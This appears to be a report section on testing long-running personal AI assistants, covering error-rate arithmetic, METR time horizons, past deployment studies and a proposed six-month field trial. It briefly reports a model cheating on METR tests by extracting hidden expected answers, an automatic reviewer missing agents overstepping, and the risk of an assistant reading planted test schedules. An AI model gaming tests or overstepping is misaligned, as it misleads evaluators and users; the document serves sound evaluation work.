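A target of no serious errors is stricter than most users need. If the assistant books the wrong hotel and the user cancels it the same afternoon, the mistake does little harm. The number of errors left after someone has had a chance to catch and reverse them matters more.

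An assistant that makes one serious error per thousand actions will make an average of 3.6 in six months. It can still have a 95% chance of causing no lasting harm in that time if 98.6% of those errors are caught and undone in time. That rate is demanding for any check. Claude Code's automatic reviewer missed 17% of real cases of an agent overstepping. With that miss rate, the chance of avoiding lasting harm for six months would be about 54%, even if everything the reviewer caught could be stopped.

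Testing the agent and the check on its work separately takes a few thousand trials instead of 210,000. About 3,000 flawless actions are enough to show that the agent's error rate is below one in a thousand. Testers can then plant about 210 errors, and if the check catches every one, they can be confident that it misses fewer than 1.4%. The reduction in trials depends on the planted errors resembling real ones, and on the check not tending to miss the kinds of errors the agent makes.

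The strict target still applies to actions that can't be undone, such as a payment to a fraudster or a message that a friend has already read, but there are fewer of these. If the assistant takes one irreversible action a day, it needs an error rate of about one in 3,500 on those actions, and a test of about 10,500 of them without an error would show this. Making most actions reversible therefore also makes the assistant easier to test.

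### What a time horizon measures

Most headlines about agents that can work for 16 hours, or for a week, are based on METR's 50% time horizon, which measures how difficult a task an AI agent can manage. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs an agent on the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent should succeed half the time. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than the person, so these headlines don't show that months of reliable service are close.

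An agent that succeeds only half the time is not reliable enough to manage someone's bank account, and its time horizon, the length of task it can handle, shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports the horizons at 50 percent and at a higher success rate for a model from late 2025, and Every's *The fallacy of the 16 hour agent* reports both for a stronger model from 2026.

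| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | more than 16 hours | a little over 3 hours |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, and very short ones. As a rough guide, a curve of the same shape that passes through 16 hours at 50% and three hours at 80% reaches 99% at about four minutes. Even 99% reliability would allow 36 failures in the six-month assistant's 3,600 actions. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow about as fast as the published ones, so the 99% horizon may soon be longer than four minutes.

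Measurements at the top of the scale are uncertain too. METR (2026) calls those above 16 hours unreliable because it had relatively few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to a second-hand account, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles every 3.6 months. The length is presumably measured at 50% success.

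Even an exact horizon of six months wouldn't mean six months of reliable service. METR explains that solving a thousand separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task. Most of what the six-month assistant does is a one-minute task done thousands of times, well within the horizon of any recent model. The work is difficult because of the number of repetitions and the ongoing matters that connect them, such as a dispute with a landlord that resurfaces every few weeks. METR's tasks are self-contained, so they don't include such matters. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, quotes METR's acknowledgment that very few of its tasks penalize mistakes. None of the tasks involves dealing with other agents.

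Results on real work are lower than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents independently completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing one kind of infrastructure code. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data and nine minutes from Google's. The 16-minute figure includes his adjustment for vague requests and broken tools. These are research tasks inside AI companies, so the results don't transfer directly to managing a calendar, but they suggest how much a tidy benchmark can overstate an agent's reliability.

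OpenAI also has a benchmark closer to a personal assistant's work, with errands such as filling a grocery cart or planning meals. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% on it, against 49.3% for GPT-5.2 from December 2025, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. The score measures how well answers meet criteria written by users, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of answers contain serious errors. Progress has been fast, but distinguishing an error rate of one in a thousand from one in 70,000 would take a much more precise evaluation than distinguishing 49% from 80%.

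### What long deployments have found

Instead of using a benchmark, researchers can have someone use an agent in daily life for a long period. Some of the longest trials of this kind are also the oldest. Electric Elves ran for seven months in the research group that built it. *Beyond the elves* (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008) reports that when a version that monitored travel went to DARPA, the US defence research agency, things "did not go exactly as planned".

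In the early 2000s, Honeywell's Independent LifeStyle Assistant ran for six months in the homes of elderly people, to help them live at home for longer and to ease the load on their carers (Haight, Kiff and colleagues, *The Independent LifeStyle Assistant™ (I.L.S.A.)*). Sensors tracked people's movements and whether they took their medicine, and sent the data over the internet to a central computer (Krichbaum, 2004, *Pilot Test of the Independent Lifestyle Assistant (ILSA) to Increase Elder Independence*). The work raised a concern about how users respond to unreliable automation. Ho, Kiff and colleagues reviewed research on trust and complacency and concluded that older adults may be more at risk from faulty automation than younger ones. If that is right, a trial with students or engineers will make an assistant for older people look safer than it is.

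A later study, of a system called HomeAssist, was better designed to measure benefits. For nine months, HomeAssist gave reminders, safety alerts and checks on daily activities to 16 frail older people who lived alone. The researchers compared them with 16 people who didn't have the system, matched for age, gender, cognition and frailty. They assessed everyone at the start, at six months and at nine months, and asked both participants and carers how well each person was managing. Carers' reports matter because a person who has stopped doing something for themselves may not notice.

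The most elaborate attempt to measure learning was in CALO, a six-year American project to build an office assistant, which later led to Siri. Each year participants used CALO for a week while it learned about them. An independent evaluator then put the same questions to two versions of the assistant, one with what it had learned and one without. A typical question was to rank five possible meeting times. This comparison separates the effect of learning from the assistant's other abilities, and it is still a good idea for any agent with a memory.

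However, the scoring gave points for uninformative answers, which raised the score of the version without learning and left less room for learning to show. CALO got 0 to 4 points for each ranking, depending on how closely it correlated with the right one, and a ranking with no correlation got 2. On questions with two possible answers, each asked in three variants, a version that always gave the first answer had an even chance of getting at least two of the three right. Participants also had to work in a special location with guidance on what to do, rather than at their own desks, and a week is too short for anyone's habits to change much.

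Most trials with language models last only weeks. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a 14-day trial in which 19 people completed 1,093 sessions, about four a day each, with an emotional-support companion called PAIR. PAIR remembered people's recurring concerns, their corrections and whether earlier advice had worked. Participants rated its guidance as more helpful over time, and their messages became shorter. But within the two weeks it also forgot some corrections and repeated its advice, which are the faults that matter most in a long relationship.

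The shorter messages could mean that PAIR and its users had built common ground, or that the users were getting tired of typing. Even 1,093 sessions without a serious error would have shown, at best, that such errors occur in fewer than about one in 365 sessions.

Other recent studies ran a little longer. A trial of Therabot, a mental-health chatbot, had four weeks of daily use followed by four weeks of use on demand, and several others lasted three or four weeks. The longest controlled study that *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes took 12 weeks and measured intimacy and self-disclosure. Anthropic's office shop ran for months, but it served a whole office, and its model changed during that time. Benefits found early may also fade. Quan and colleagues cite an analysis of 32 randomised trials of support chatbots that found significant short-term improvements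 in depression and anxiety but no significant long-term ones. Most of those trials didn't follow people beyond eight weeks, so there is little evidence on whether the benefits last or fade.

Research on human-agent teams doesn't fill the gap. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies with real participants from 2007 to 2024. Most of the work concerned how teams divide up roles and coordinate. The review describes how a team improves over the long term as "significantly underexplored".

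### How a long trial can mislead

A short trial includes very few of the events that make long service difficult. If each user has one important change every six months, such as a new job or a diagnosis, a 14-day study of 19 people should include about one and a half such changes in total. A small trial can also miss uncommon types of users. If one person in ten reacts badly to an assistant, a study of 15 people has about a 21% chance of including no one who does.

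People also behave differently at first, as the blind museum visitors did when they tried out their robot's functions out of curiosity. Averages over a whole trial mix this early period with later use, so researchers should report results month by month.

People often leave a trial because the assistant failed them, so counting only those who remain can make it look more reliable than it is. In a hypothetical trial of 100 people, the assistant makes a serious error for 40, and half of those give up. Six of the other 60 leave because they are busy. Of the 74 who remain, 20 had a serious error, or 27%, although the rate among everyone who started is 40%. Researchers can avoid this by counting everyone who started and asking those who leave why they did.

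Mitchell and colleagues add that people who know researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently, and that people willing to take part in such a study aren't typical. Someone who knows that a university is watching their assistant's purchases may check them more carefully than usual, which would make the person and assistant look safer together than they are.

A trial should log every minute of human support, because the researchers' own help is easy to overlook and ordinary customers won't get it. In *From Our Lab to Their Homes* (Mahmood and Huang, 2024), 15 older adults used Amazon's Alexa at home for a month, with ChatGPT added for the last two weeks. The researchers spent about three hours with each participant, gave extensive demonstrations and kept answering questions about other gadgets. One participant said she had kept discovering new uses because the researchers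 kept suggesting things to try. People who had owned such devices for years without this help often didn't know many of the functions.

Recruitment was also hard. Mahmood and Huang contacted about ten community centres, heard back from three and ended up with one lasting partner. Participants then brought in their friends, which made the group larger but less varied. They cite a recent review that found only 21 long-term studies of voice assistants in older people's homes.

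If every participant in a trial gets a new language model in month three, researchers can't separate the effect of the update from the effect of three months' use. One solution is to give the update to a randomly chosen half of the participants a month before the rest. This is better than freezing the model, which would exclude one of the main sources of problems in real service.

Simulated users avoid most of these problems. A language model can play 59 people for six months in a few days, without anyone dropping out, and repeat the same month with a different assistant. It can also rehearse a fraud or a missed prescription without hurting anyone. But simulated users change only as programmed, and those in MultiSessionCollab never changed. If they get bored of approving requests or forget how to plan a week, they do so at a rate the programmer chose, and the result depends on that rate.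 They also usually correct each mistake, while a real person may put up with ten mediocre bookings. Simulation is therefore good for testing how an agent responds when a person changes, but it is weak evidence about how people change when they live with an agent.

### A six-month test

The literature doesn't contain a complete test of this kind, but it has most of the parts. The design below puts them together.

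Testers would first run the assistant through thousands of rare and dangerous situations in a simulation with copies of email, calendar, banking and shopping services. An assistant that failed these tests would not go into anyone's home.

The field trial would then have three groups of about 60 people, assigned at random. The first group uses the assistant normally for six months, and the testers do nothing except count serious errors. Sixty people are just enough for the arithmetic above, if none of them has a serious error. The second group uses the same assistant, but the testers plant events in its work. The third group has no assistant, so the testers can compare its members' skills with those of people who use one. If 30% of people are likely to leave, each group needs to start with about 86.

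| What the testers plant | What should happen | What they count |
|---|---|---|
| A change of preference, temporary in half of the cases | The assistant follows it after one or two corrections, and goes back when a temporary one ends | Corrections needed, and returns to the old behaviour |
| An irrelevant fact, such as a taste for short novels | Nothing changes in unrelated tasks | Settings that differ from a run without the memory |
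| A withdrawn permission | The assistant stops at once, and is still not using it months later | Every use or attempted use after withdrawal |
| A wrong but reversible booking | The user notices and refuses it | Bad bookings accepted, and good ones refused |

Preferences are the hardest of these to plant, because nobody can be told to want something. Testers can ask people to act out a change, but this may not work at home. When Mahmood and Huang asked participants to describe prescribed symptoms to a voice assistant, many asked about their own health instead. It would be better to plant invented changes in the simulation and record real ones in the field, through a short monthly interview that the assistant can't access. A study of 60 people over six months should yield dozens of real changes.

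Testers should check whether a withdrawn permission stays withdrawn the next day, after the software has summarised the instruction, and after a model update. They should use an account with a small balance, so that a failure costs little, and take the result from the shop's or bank's records, not the assistant's report. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that choosing a tool, running it and achieving the intended result are separate events, and that an evaluation has to check the last one.

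The assistant must not find out which events the researchers have planted. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same setup, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. A personal assistant can cheat even more easily, because it reads its user's email and will see any schedule of planted events that the researchers send to participants.

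People should also write the planted events rather than leave them to models. In METR's November update, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Four measures would then run through the whole trial:

- **Correction burden** is the time the user spends each week on approving, correcting and checking. The testers should count repeated corrections separately, since PAIR's users had to deal with a companion that forgot them. An assistant that saves two hours a week and takes 90 minutes to supervise is worth much less than its success rate suggests.
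- **Recovery** is how long an error lasts, from the moment it happens until someone has noticed it and put right everything that followed from it. Cancelling a wrong hotel doesn't count as recovery if the matching flight is still booked.
- **Reliance** is how well people tell good actions from bad ones. One planted mistake per person per month gives 60 cases a month, which is barely enough to detect even a large decline, such as a fall in refusals from 17% to 5%. More frequent mistakes would detect smaller declines but might teach people to distrust a good assistant. Participants need to agree to planted mistakes in advance and hear afterwards which ones they were.
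- **Retained skill** is how well people plan a week on their own. Everyone would do this at the start, after three months and after six. The group without an assistant shows how much people improve simply by repeating the exercise. Those with an assistant should try again after a few weeks without it, because the colonoscopy studies leave open whether lost skill comes back once people stop using AI.

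The trial should end with a planned week without the assistant, after the testers have made sure that prescriptions and urgent bills don't depend on it. This would show which appointments people miss, which jobs nobody remembers how to do, and which subscriptions and half-finished bookings only the assistant was tracking.

By then the provider will probably have replaced the model at least once, so some of the results will come from a model no longer in use. Testers can still reuse the planted events, in simulation before each update and with a small group of volunteers afterwards, changing the details each time so that the next model can't have learned the answers. A full six-month trial would then be necessary only when something basic changes, such as how the assistant stores memories or what kinds of payment it can make.
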